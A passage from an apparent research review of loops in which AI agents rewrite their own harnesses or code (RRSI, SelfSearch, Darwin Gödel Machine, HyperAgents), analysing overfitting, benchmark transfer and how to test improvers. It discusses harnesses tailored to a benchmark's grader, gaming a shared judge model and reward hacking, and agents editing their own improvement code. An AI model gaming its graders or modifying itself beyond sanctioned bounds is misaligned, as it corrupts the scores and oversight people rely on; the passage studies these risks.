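where ΔC is the relative increase in tokens and ΔS the gain in score. On Terminal-Bench, where an evaluation consists of 178 runs, the rule allows 10% more tokens plus 25% for every additional success. One candidate gained seven successes and used 130% more tokens, which was under its limit of 185%. Another gained three, which was within the noise band, and used 26% more tokens, so the loop rejected it. Gains inside the band can still pass if the candidate saves tokens or introduces a new kind of component, so this is a looser filter than a statistical test.

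Xia and colleagues evolved three harnesses around Claude Opus 4.8, one each for coding, office work and engineering. They ran every search twice. Three of the eight benchmarks guided the searches, and the other five were unseen.

| Benchmark | Role | Original | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (coding) | Search | 74.2 | 80.2 | 82.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Unseen | 82.0 | 83.8 | 83.4 |
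| Harvey LAB (legal work), 120 tasks | Search | 89.4 | 90.5 | 90.8 |
| Harvey LAB, 40 other tasks | Held out | 86.9 | 89.2 | 88.8 |
| JobBench (office work) | Unseen | 36.0 | 40.7 | 41.3 |
| GDPval (office work) | Unseen | 48.8 | 52.3 | 51.7 |
| APEX-Agents (office work) | Unseen | 34.2 | 37.9 | 38.2 |
| EngDesign (engineering) | Search | 50.0 | 54.9 | 54.3 |
| Frontier-Eng (engineering) | Unseen | 17.7 | 22.0 | 22.0 |

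Every score rose in both runs, and the two runs agree closely, which is stronger evidence of repeatability than AIDE² offers. But the unseen benchmarks for each harness came only from its own field, so the results don't show that a harness evolved on legal documents would help with engineering.

RRSI and four earlier methods, including Meta-Harness and AHE, started from the same harness with the same number of candidates. On the 40 held-out Harvey tasks, all five methods scored within 0.7 points of one another. On the three unseen office benchmarks, RRSI averaged 43.6, against 40.6 for Meta-Harness and 39.7 for the original harness. AHE and one other method scored below the original. Testing only on held-out tasks from the same benchmark would not have revealed these differences.

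The evolved harnesses suggest why. Meta-Harness wrote a 730-word procedure that follows the Harvey grading scheme, down to the kinds of legal detail that earn marks. RRSI kept only four of the 32 edits it evaluated. These make the agent reread its finished files and look for omissions, such as a figure from the source documents that it left out. Such checks are useful in most office work.

### Removing RRSI's constraints

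Xia and colleagues repeated the legal-work search without the proposal rules, without the selection rules and without either.

| Version | Harvey search tasks | Average on three unseen benchmarks | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| No constraints | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| Without selection rules | 91.5 | 41.0 | 3.59 million |
| Without proposal rules | 90.7 | 41.9 | 2.69 million |
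| Full RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

Among the four evolved versions, each one that scored higher on the search tasks scored lower on the unseen benchmarks. Without constraints, the loop gained 3.4 points on the search tasks but only 0.6 on the unseen benchmarks. Both groups of rules helped, and the selection rules also prevented most of the increase in cost.

The experiment removes whole groups of rules, so it doesn't identify which rule matters. The model that screens edits for benchmark details seems unlikely to be what matters. In the coding search, it rejected only one of the 38 edits it read, for changing a different component from the one the edit had declared. The screen may have discouraged edits with benchmark details in advance, but it didn't catch any in that search.

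Extra computation or a shared grader could also explain the transfer. The full RRSI harness uses 55% more tokens than the original, and Xia and colleagues did not give the original the same computation. Extra tokens can't fully explain the transfer, since the version with no constraints used far more and transferred far less. Gemini 3.5 Flash judges the Harvey tasks and APEX-Agents and helps to judge JobBench, so a harness could do better on all three by producing work that this model tends to rate highly. But the gains also appear on GDPval, which uses other judges, and on the engineering tasks, which simulators grade.

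*HarnessCompass* similarly uses a gate against task-specific changes and edits separate components in separate tracks. It also asks the agent for first-person feedback on its work to supplement the records of its attempts.

### SelfSearch: revising an agent without task scores

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) gives its proposer no benchmark tasks or scores. A coding agent edits its own code and saves a full record of the session. The edited agent then reads the records from the previous round and edits itself again, for ten rounds. Two versions develop side by side and can read each other's records. One has instructions to add new abilities, and the other has instructions to get better at changing course when a plan fails. The loop keeps every revision that runs properly.

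Yang and colleagues tested both final agents on three coding benchmarks, without choosing between them. They ran the search once with GPT-5.6 models and once with DeepSeek-V4 models.

| Tasks solved | GPT, original | GPT, two final agents | DeepSeek, original | DeepSeek, two final agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (120 tasks) | 75.0% | 77.5%, 75.0% | 81.7% | 86.7%, 86.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (60 tasks) | 53.3% | 60.0%, 58.3% | 68.3% | 66.7%, 73.3% |
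| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | 43.8% | 55.1%, 44.9% | 65.2% | 73.0%, 71.9% |

The two final agents' average score is higher than the original agent's in all six comparisons. Several of the differences amount to only a few tasks, and the search was run only once per model family. But the loop didn't use any benchmark results, so the scores can't have been inflated by selecting agents that happened to do well on the benchmarks. Extra computation can't explain the DeepSeek gains either, because the final agents cost less per task than the original on all three benchmarks.

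Without scores, the agent still gets some guidance from error messages and from testing its edits. Yang and colleagues also refined the written goals and advice in pilot searches by reading what the agents did, without running benchmarks. For instance, they advised the DeepSeek version to avoid unnecessary planning steps. The models also contain knowledge of what good coding agents look like. The original agent could change a file only by replacing all of it. The searches soon added tools to replace a passage and view selected lines, which are standard in other coding agents. Part of the gain may therefore come from catching up with common practice, and a better-equipped starting agent might gain less.

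The editing work guides the search because it involves inspecting code, fixing errors and running checks, which the benchmarks also require. But the search can overfit to this work. From the eighth round on, every change in the GPT search concerned reading the records of earlier sessions, yet neither final GPT agent used the record reader on any of the 269 benchmark tasks. By contrast, the tool for replacing a passage of text was used on more than 70% of them.

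Two further experiments tested parts of the design on SWE-bench Verified. Without the session records, the average success rate was 2.1 percentage points lower with GPT and 2.9 lower with DeepSeek. When the original agent made all the edits, it was 1.7 and 2.9 points lower, respectively. These differences amount to only four to seven successes out of 240, so both parts of the design plausibly help, but the evidence is weak.

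SelfSearch also did about as well as two loops that chose their edits using scores on ten development tasks. With DeepSeek, its two agents solved 87.3% of the remaining SWE-bench Verified tasks, against 81.8% and 86.4% for those loops. With GPT, the results were mixed. This is weak evidence against using scores in general, because scores on ten tasks are very noisy and the methods had different budgets.

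### What each design withholds and what it costs

| Design | What it withholds | Tasks used in the search | Cost of the search | Parts tested by removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE² | Private scores, from the inner agent only | Three families of AI research tasks | 100 agents over eight days | None |
| RRSI | No scores on the search tasks, but it blocks edits with benchmark details | One benchmark per field | About 7,700 agent runs for the legal-work harness | Proposal rules and selection rules, each as a group |
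| SelfSearch | All benchmark tasks and scores | Edits to its own code | $6.52 with GPT, $4.03 with DeepSeek | Session records and the evolving improver |

AIDE² and RRSI use far more tokens than SelfSearch because they run every candidate on a whole set of tasks, often several times. The 7,700 runs come from testing 32 candidates twice on each of 120 tasks, at roughly two million tokens per run. SelfSearch uses tokens only for the editing sessions, so it cannot detect a harmful revision that runs without errors. One of its DeepSeek agents ended slightly below the original on SWE-bench Multilingual.

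RRSI's results also show that transfer within a field doesn't require varied tasks, since one benchmark was enough once the loop's edits were constrained. It is untested whether varied tasks would extend these gains to other fields. AIDE²'s weather result suggests they might, but it comes from a single task, and AIDE²'s task variety, private scores and fixed budget all changed together, so the result can't be credited to variety alone.

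The published scores aren't comparable enough to rank the three designs. RRSI's first run gained 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and SelfSearch with DeepSeek gained 5.0, and the benchmark was unseen in both cases. But the two used different models, starting harnesses and selections of tasks, any of which could account for the gap.

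## Whether more capable agents make more general changes

AIDE², RRSI and SelfSearch limit overfitting through the design of the loop. But narrow changes may come mainly from weak agents, and a more capable agent might make general changes even in a simple loop. Whether this is true depends on what "more capable" means, because an agent can be better in three ways, and being better in one doesn't always mean being better in the others.

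### Three meanings of "a better agent"

An agent can be better at doing tasks, so it scores higher with the same harness. It can be better at improving a system, which means working out why attempts fail and proposing changes that help on later tasks. It can also be better at using a changed harness, for instance by opening the right instructions when a task needs them and following them to the end.

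The proposer in a loop needs to be good at improving systems, while the executor needs the other two skills. If one model does both jobs and a stronger model produces a larger gain, we can't tell which skill was responsible. The stronger model may have written better changes or made better use of ordinary ones.

### One metric or many

In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that skill at tasks turns into skill at improving AI systems. Lambert expects agents to do well at optimising a single metric, as autoresearch does with validation loss. But building a good model means balancing many metrics, which Lambert calls "a very different skill set". One example is post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the challenge in post-training is gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially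 without damaging the model on other tasks.

If Lambert is right, a loop that tries to improve one ability should often damage others. Some earlier results fit this. Scores on science questions fell when Qu and colleagues' agent worked on its factual knowledge, and scores for following instructions were lower with all ten of Chen, Wen and Kirchner's training methods.

However, a person can often combine several metrics into one score for a loop to optimise. AIDE² averages results from three families of tasks, and *MoMHa* (2026) optimises harnesses for accuracy, safety and token use together. People still have to choose and weight the metrics. A full test of Lambert's argument therefore has to include work for which nobody supplies a score.

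### An early loop that needed a strong model

The choice of model looked decisive in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023). The experiment began with an "improver", a short program that prompts a language model to write several better versions of a piece of code and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers ran the improver on its own code, then ran the result on itself. They scored each improver by the average quality of its solutions to a separate task, which was to work out which bits of a string determine its label when some of the labels are wrong.

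One to three rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4 raised the average score on unseen instances of the task, but the same loop lowered it with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

GPT-4's changes also carried over to other problems. Zelikman and colleagues tested one of the better improvers from these runs on five new tasks, and it beat the original improver on all of them. The gains ranged from 1.5 points on an assignment problem to 53.9 points on 3-SAT, a kind of logic puzzle. While rewriting the improver, GPT-4 was given only a template with placeholders for the task, so it couldn't easily have written details of the task into the code.

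In each version of the experiment, the same model rewrote the improver and worked inside it, so GPT-3.5 may have written bad improvers or used reasonable ones badly. Telling these apart requires one model to write the changes and another to work with them.

### Changing the proposer and keeping the executor

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, separated the two roles. For an executor f and a proposer e, they measured

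gain(f, e) = (score of f while e updates its harness) − (score of f with the original harness).

The executor works through tasks in batches, and the proposer revises the harness after each batch. Each task is scored before the proposer sees the result, so the proposer can't raise the score by writing down an answer it has just seen.

Lin and colleagues compared seven proposers by averaging the gains each produced in the same three executors. On each of three benchmarks, the best and worst proposers were at most 3.1 percentage points apart, and no proposer was best on all three. For example, Qwen3-235B was the best proposer on SWE-bench Verified, with an average gain of 8.2 points, and the worst on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, where its average gain was 0.6 points.

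The smallest proposer, Qwen3.5-9B, had the largest average gain on SkillsBench, a set of tasks that reward following the right procedure. Its gain was 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. On one data-processing task, both proposers wrote skills with the same sequence of steps. Either skill raised the executor's score from 0.67 to 1.0 because it included a filter that the executor had missed.

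Lin and colleagues conclude that developers should spend on a better executor rather than a better proposer. But their experiment could easily miss real differences between proposers. The SkillsBench percentages imply 86 tasks, so the 9B model's lead over Opus is about four extra successes in 258 attempts. The score also includes early tasks that the executor attempted before the harness had changed much. And most of the gains were small, which left little room for a large gap between proposers.

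*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) did find large gaps. It gave five proposers the same simple harnesses to improve. Each proposer could edit nearly any file, choose which tasks to run and decide which version to submit. A server then scored that version on tasks the proposer had never been able to access. The table shows what share of the distance to a perfect score each proposer closed when all five used the same coding tool.

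| Proposer | OfficeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 48% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51% | 15% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 41% | 16% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14% | 2% | 4% |

Ursekar and colleagues treat differences smaller than about 5 to 7 points as noise, so the ranking of the middle proposers is uncertain on two of the three benchmarks. Opus 5 leads Terra by far more than that on all three. Every proposer on a given benchmark had the same executor, so better use of the harness can't explain the lead.

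The proposer's task differed between the two experiments. Lin and colleagues' proposers mostly wrote skills from records they were given, using a fixed prompt. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, a proposer also had to plan its own tests under a limited budget, separate real gains from noise and change code without breaking it. More models may be able to write adequate skills than can run the whole improvement process well. In the same experiments, proposers that changed the harness more broadly also tended to gain more on held-out tasks. Proposers rarely read failure records in detail, and those that did gained no more than the others.

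A comparison of two proposers in *Evo-Bench* (2026) suggests that the right proposer can also depend on the executor. GLM-5.2 finished ahead of Qwen3.7-Max with all three executors, by 1.3, 2.0 and 5.7 points, and its lead was largest when it was also the executor. With that executor, Qwen3.7-Max's harness showed the kind of trade-off Lambert describes, raising the score on search tasks from 18.0 to 38.3 but lowering it on general tasks from 73.4 to 46.9. GLM-5.2's harness raised both scores, to 35.6 and 80.3.

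None of these comparisons shows that a stronger proposer makes more general changes in the broad sense. *HarnessOpt-Bench* tests harnesses on new tasks from the same benchmark, so a shortcut that works across the whole benchmark would still pass. A stronger proposer may also know more about public benchmarks, as the cooling recipe in the evolved ALFWorld program suggests, and could write that knowledge into a harness. Zelikman and colleagues chose lesser-known tasks partly because solutions to famous ones are easy to find online.

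### Which executors benefit

Lin and colleagues also compared six executors, using three proposers, and recorded each executor's largest gain. The table shows each executor's score before and after that gain, in percent.

| Executor | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 → 8.0 | 3.6 → 4.6 | 0.0 → 5.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 → 40.0 | 25.0 → 29.3 | 4.7 → 5.8 |
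| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 → 42.0 | 28.0 → 35.0 | 0.0 → 7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 → 68.4 | 42.4 → 46.0 | 5.8 → 20.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 → 76.0 | 54.0 → 57.2 | 24.4 → 27.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2 → 76.8 | 61.0 → 64.6 | 25.6 → 31.4 |

On every benchmark, a model between the weakest and the strongest gained the most (19.3, 7.0 and 15.1 points). Lin and colleagues suggest that strong models gain less because they already solve most of the tasks. That can't be the whole explanation, because Opus failed about three quarters of the tasks on SkillsBench and still gained much less than Haiku.

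The weakest models often failed to use the new material at all. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B opened at least one skill in 25% of its attempts, while Opus did so in 96%. Sometimes Qwen identified the right skill but made the request in a form the system didn't recognise. When it opened a skill, it followed the advice 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus.

Agents also need to follow the skills they open. Qwen3-235B opened skills as often as Opus but followed them only 35% of the time, and it gained 1.1 points. Weaker models also drifted from the instructions as they worked. A language-model judge scored Qwen3-32B's adherence at 0.52 just after it opened a skill and 0.13 at the end of the task, whereas Opus's score fell only from 0.89 to 0.80.

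A good general change can therefore look useless if researchers test it with an executor that doesn't follow it. This can also happen on a held-out test, so a failure to transfer doesn't always mean that the change was narrow.

### Whether changes follow from the failures shown

If a proposer diagnoses well, its proposals should at least fix the failure it has just examined. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) tested this using the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine. That system picks one of an agent's failed tasks at random. A reasoning model reads the record of that task and proposes an improvement, and a coding agent then makes the change. If the choice of task had no influence on the change, the new agent should solve that task about as often as any other task its parent failed.

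Across 145 changes, the new agents solved the failed task that prompted the change 8.3% of the time and the parent's other failed tasks 11.6% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to +2.0 percentage points, so there is no sign that changes repaired the failures that prompted them more often than other failures. The test would very probably have detected a 10-point advantage, but it could have missed a small one.

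Changes that fix widespread faults could generalise well, since they should help with many failures equally. The Darwin Gödel Machine instructs its proposer not to write a fix for just one issue, but most changes still weren't broadly useful. In the main run on SWE-bench Verified, a typical change repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6.

The scores rose anyway because the system kept the versions that did well. Rong He simulated the run with changes that had no effect on average but varied as much as the real ones. The median best score in the simulations was 0.51, and the real run reached 0.50. Selection alone could therefore have produced a gain of that size, without a proposer that could diagnose the failures. The actual gain could still be real, because some of the simulated changes were real improvements.

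Higher-scoring agents also didn't make better changes, on average, as the run went on. Self-editing did raise the chance of getting a working agent, which gave the loop more working candidates to choose from. On SWE-bench Verified, that chance was 49% when each agent edited itself and 33% when the original agent made all the edits.

Rong He then ran controlled experiments in which small models revised their own written instructions. Qwen3-4B received a question it had got wrong, along with the correct answer, and rewrote its instructions. With the new instructions, it solved that question 52% of the time, compared with 27% for other failed questions. But across all 180 questions, accuracy fell by an average of 19 percentage points. Many of the answers that became wrong were too long or in the wrong format, because the model had rewritten the line that controlled length and format.

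The result was different when the instructions contained planted errors, such as a rule to round every arithmetic result to the nearest ten. Many failures then shared one cause, and removing it helped with all of them. Revisions raised accuracy by 5.4 points on average, but the model sometimes misread the fault. Another planted rule required counts to be written as words, so the model answered "five" where the answer key had "5". None of the 12 revisions prompted by that kind of failure fixed the problem, and two stated the rule more firmly.

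A second study protected the answer format and tested the revisions on questions that no editing or selection step had used. Qwen3-4B was 20 points more likely to repair a failure when it saw that failure instead of a similar one. Phi-4-mini, another small model, improved by 7 points, which could be chance. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the held-out questions rose by 2.2 to 4.4 points when the instructions contained the planted rounding rule, but fell slightly when the instructions were clean.

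How far a repair generalises therefore depends partly on why the tasks fail. Even a small model can make a change with wide effects when many tasks fail for the same reason, but if each task fails for its own reason, a repair to one may not help the others. These experiments used only small models as editors, so they can't show whether a stronger one would find shared causes that the small models missed.

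### Failures that harness changes left behind

Some failures have a shared cause that a harness can't easily remove. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* using DeepPlanning, a benchmark in which an agent looks up flights, hotels and attractions and writes a travel plan. They separated process failures, such as repeating one search until the steps run out, from content failures, in which the agent delivers a poor plan. A stronger model, Kimi K3, proposed changes to the harness of two small Qwen models. The researchers kept 72 of the 120 tasks out of the loop.

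| Score on held-out tasks | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness and weights | 0.164 | 0.323 |
| Evolved harness only | 0.297 | 0.442 |
| Trained weights only | 0.290 | 0.454 |
| Both | 0.379 | 0.449 |

The evolved harness helped both models, and the gains on held-out tasks were similar to or larger than those on development tasks. Most of the 4B model's improvement came from delivering a plan more often, since an undelivered plan scores zero. Its delivery rate on the development tasks rose from 59% to 88%. On tasks where it delivered a plan with both versions of the harness, the quality of the plans hardly changed.

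Content failures didn't fall for either model. For the 4B model, they rose from 10% to 28% of attempts. Part of this rise comes from how content failures are defined. An attempt counts as one only if it shows no signs of other failures, so an agent that stops going in circles but hands in a poor plan now counts as a content failure.

Tian and colleagues trained the small models on the models' own best attempts with the evolved harness. This cut the 9B model's content failures on held-out tasks from 28% to 5%. It mainly taught the 4B model to finish, and left its content failures unchanged. The rule that harness changes fix process and training fixes content therefore describes the 9B model better than the 4B model.

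The limit may also come from the information given to the proposer, Kimi K3. Its summary began with statistics about the harness's own checks and didn't break down why the scorer penalised plans. Kimi K3 answered in a single call and had no tools to investigate further. For example, the scorer penalised the 9B agent for submitting several drafts of a plan, but the summary didn't mention this. The agent submitted several drafts in 25.5% of attempts before the changes and 25.0% after them.

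A more capable proposer can't fix a fault it has no evidence of, so better feedback could matter more than a better model. But this explanation is unproven. Tian and colleagues found no measurable gain when they added the missing breakdown for another model, Gemma 4 12B.

The executor also limited the gains. Three other small models gained nothing from five rounds of harness changes. The plans they did deliver scored only 0.13 to 0.17 out of 1, so delivering more of them could add little to their results.

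### No fixed order of proposers

In an exploratory experiment on the card game Combat, the strongest models did not produce the agents that scored highest on new instances of medium difficulty. Xu and colleagues used one method with three models to improve an existing harness, DeepSeek Harness, and let it change its own improvement procedure as well. The original harness scored 0.751 on these instances, and the versions produced with DeepSeek, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1.326, 1.274 and 0.941 respectively.

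All three models improved the harness, but Opus 5.5, a strong model on many other tests, came last by a wide margin. It also suggested the fewest changes (57, compared with 107 for Sol and 127 for DeepSeek). DeepSeek may have had an advantage because the harness was designed for it.

This is evidence against assuming a simple ranking, but it doesn't support the reverse ranking either. The experiment covers one game, and the scores have no error bars. The gap between DeepSeek and Sol could easily be chance. Combat also rewards one idea, a program that compares whole combat plans, so a single lucky discovery can raise a score a lot. None of these scores is for harder instances or another game, so they don't show whose changes were the most general.

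Models well below the frontier can also make changes that help with new tasks. In *Self-Harness* (2026), three open-weight models improved their own harnesses on three benchmarks, and scores rose on both the search tasks and the held-out tasks in all nine combinations. GLM-5's score rose from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks across several apps. The loop rejected changes that helped one set of tasks at the expense of the other, so the held-out tasks seem to have had some influence on selection, and the reported gains on them may be slightly too high.

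### Performance on AI research

Improving a small harness is a much narrower task than improving a whole AI system. RSI Bench, which Scale AI released in December 2026, covers more of that work. Its 45 tasks come from ten areas of AI research, such as choosing training data, designing model architectures and making models run faster. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports results for 13 models, with three attempts at each task. The agent starts from a working baseline, has up to 12 hours on an H100 chip and can check its progress on validation data, but is scored on a hidden test.

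The score is the percentage of the gap between the baseline and the best possible result that the agent closes. If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent reaches 74%, the agent has closed 63 of the remaining 89 points, or 71%. On average, GPT-6.2 Astra closed 29.7% of the gap and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model.

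Each RSI Bench task has its own score to optimise, so these figures measure how well agents handle many separate problems, not how well they balance competing goals within one system. They may therefore support Lambert less than they seem to. Progress is also fast. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 24.9%.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without a ready-made metric in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* In a method they call shadow evaluation, they gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, and researchers who had written those papers graded the results. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model's data has changed. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing time for experiments.

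The agents did the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But the finished papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents dropped promising ideas after small tests, often on artificial data, and settled on weak negative results. Both agents used less than half of their model budget. An automated reviewer found many of the faults human experts later raised, but the agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study.

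This study is the closest available test of Lambert's distinction, and its results support it. The agents could carry out each step but struggled to judge which direction was worth pursuing. GPT-5.6 Sol, given one of the same questions in a different harness, failed in many of the same ways. Still, the study covers only two questions, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and stronger models have come out since. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of the core team already doubted that runaway self-improvement was close.

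### Why low scores do not establish overfitting

Detecting overfitting requires comparing an agent's gain on the feedback signal with its gain elsewhere, so a low score on a broad test isn't enough to show it. Suppose two agents each close 30% of the gap on a hidden test, but one closes 31% on its validation data and the other closes 60%. Only the second shows clear signs of overfitting. Yi and Gosai report the hidden scores but not the matching validation scores.

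The way RSI Bench defines its scores also keeps them low. The benchmark may count 100% accuracy or zero loss as the best possible result, even when that isn't achievable. If a baseline has a loss of 3.0 and no method could get below 2.7, a perfect researcher would close only 10% of the gap to zero, which could partly explain the low pre-training scores. The benchmark's reviewers also accept only tasks that are still hard for leading models. Among the failures that Yi and Gosai describe, taking shortcuts can be a form of overfitting, but stopping early and testing the wrong ideas are not.

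The shadow evaluations are even harder to explain by overfitting, because the agents' own automated reviewer rejected their drafts in every round. Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant reward hacking. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, rather than fitting their papers to the reviewer.

Kirgis and colleagues saw something closer to overfitting when they gave a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, the logs of their two pilot runs and a list of failures to prevent, and asked it to improve the agents' harness. They report that it gave too much weight to a single example and made broad changes to the rules, none of which seemed to solve the underlying problems. This is weak evidence about strong proposers in general, because the researchers didn't measure the effect of these changes separately and Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities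 in frontier AI research. Two pilot runs also give any proposer very little evidence for telling a recurring fault from an accident.

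## Testing whether a loop has produced a better improver

*HarnessOpt-Bench* and similar experiments compare different models as proposers. Some loops instead keep the same model and rewrite the improver around it. The aim is for each new improver to find larger gains than the last, which could speed up progress without a better model.

An agent's task score can rise round after round even if the improver never changes, because each round starts from the best agent so far. A rising score therefore does not show that the loop has produced a better improver.

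### Why the record of one run is not enough

During a run, the system and its improver change together. Chen and colleagues write g(s, I) for the expected gain when improver I works on system s with a fixed budget. Suppose a run begins with system s₀ and improver I₀ and later reaches s₅ and I₅. Its record contains information about g(s₀, I₀) and g(s₅, I₅). Testing whether I₅ is the better improver requires comparing both improvers on the same system, either g(s₀, I₅) with g(s₀, I₀) or g(s₅, I₅) with g(s₅, I₀). The record lacks the data for either comparison because I₅ never worked on s₀ and I₀ never worked on s₅.

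Matching the systems' scores does not solve the problem. In an example from Chen and colleagues, two systems both score zero, but any improver would raise one system's score by 0.1 and the other's by 0.8. The second system might solve most tasks and fail only because it writes its answers in the wrong format. If the early improver worked on the first system and the later improver on the second, the later one would look better by 0.7, although the two improvers are equally good. A better improver could also go undetected, because it may add little to a system that is already close to a perfect score.

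Chen and colleagues prove that if each system always comes with the same improver, no number of ordinary runs can separate the improver's contribution from that of the system it works on.

### The swap test

The direct comparison is what Chen and colleagues call a swap test. Researchers make two copies of one starting system and give one to the old improver and the other to the new one, with the same underlying model, tasks and budget. They then measure both resulting systems on tasks that neither improver used. The new improver's advantage is

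A(s) = g(s, I_new) − g(s, I_old).

Either improver could get lucky in a single run, so the test needs several runs of each. The advantage can also depend on the starting system, s. An improver might be better than its predecessor at repairing a broken agent but no better at refining a good one. A claim that one improver is better should therefore specify the starting system, or the set of starting systems over which the results were averaged. Showing that improvement is accelerating requires a series of swap tests in which the advantage grows.

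Many studies instead compare a run that can change its improver with a control run whose improver stays fixed. This shows whether letting the improver change gives better results over a whole run. But the two runs soon produce different systems, so the comparison doesn't show that a later improver would beat an earlier one from the same starting point.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's assumption

Zhang and colleagues use coding benchmarks to measure how well agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine can improve themselves. They assume that an agent that scores higher will also be better at modifying itself, because both are programming work. The system starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of all working versions. In each of 80 iterations, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants, and the parent edits its own code.

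This is plausible for writing the code, but an improver also has to decide what to change. *Hyperagents* points out that the Darwin Gödel Machine plans each change with a fixed procedure that its agents can't edit. An agent can therefore get better at carrying out plans without the plans improving.

The evolved agents became better programmers. Zhang and colleagues ran the search separately on two benchmarks, then tested the best agent from each run with different models and on the other benchmark.

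| Test | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, agent evolved on it | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| The same agent with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| The same agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on it | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot, which is good evidence that its changes were general. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained 4.5 points on SWE-bench, which is nine tasks out of 200 and could be chance. An agent evolved only on Polyglot's Python tasks did about as well in other programming languages as one evolved on all the languages.

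All these tests measure how well the agents program, not how well they improve other agents. The closest evidence on that ability comes from a run in which the original agent made every change. Scores in that run rose early and then levelled off, while the full system kept improving. Self-editing therefore seems to have helped, but Rong He's analysis of the logs suggests that it helped mainly by producing more agents that worked.

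### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine's main run also shows that an agent's own score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will perform. In the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, the agents created at iterations 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents. A loop that built only on agents that outscored their parents would have abandoned this lineage at iteration 4.

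The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a 2025 successor whose developers include Schmidhuber, bases its search on this mismatch between an agent's score and its descendants' performance. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the machine's measure, clade metaproductivity, as combining the performance of all of an agent's descendants. The name comes from "clade", the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

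In a made-up example, agent A scores 40% and its descendants score 38%, 41% and 39%, while agent B scores 35% and its descendants score 44%, 48% and 50%. A search guided by the agents' own scores would continue from A, while one guided by clade metaproductivity would continue from B. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the second kind of search as an approximation of the ideal Gödel machine. The developers prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing agents' true metaproductivity would be enough to simulate that machine, but a real search has to estimate it from a limited number of descendants.

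Clade metaproductivity is a sensible guide for a search, but it can't replace a swap test. B's descendants inherit B's code, so they may do well because B was a good starting point rather than because B was good at making changes. The measure also depends on the benchmark used to score the descendants. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with the Mendel Gödel Machine, the earlier method was the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose gain on the search tasks did not carry over to SWE-bench Pro.

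### HyperAgents makes the improver editable

HyperAgents extends the Darwin Gödel Machine to tasks other than coding, where skill at the task may have little to do with skill at editing agents. It combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which is the improver, in one program. The meta agent can edit any of the program's code, including its own, but the rules for choosing parents and scoring agents stay fixed.

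*Hyperagents* reports runs on two kinds of work at once. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In robotics, it writes reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot's behaviour during training. During the search, the reward function had to make a four-legged robot walk forward. In the final test, the agent had to write a different one, to make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median of five runs on held-out tasks.

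| System | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| HyperAgents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| HyperAgents with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| HyperAgents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

HyperAgents did significantly better than the version with a fixed improver on both tasks. But the zeros in paper review exaggerate the difference in skill, because the starting agent scored zero for not giving its answers in the required format, and part of the gain came from fixing that. HyperAgents' lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant, which suggests that an editable improver can do about as well as one that people have adapted to the task.

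### Moving the improver to a new domain

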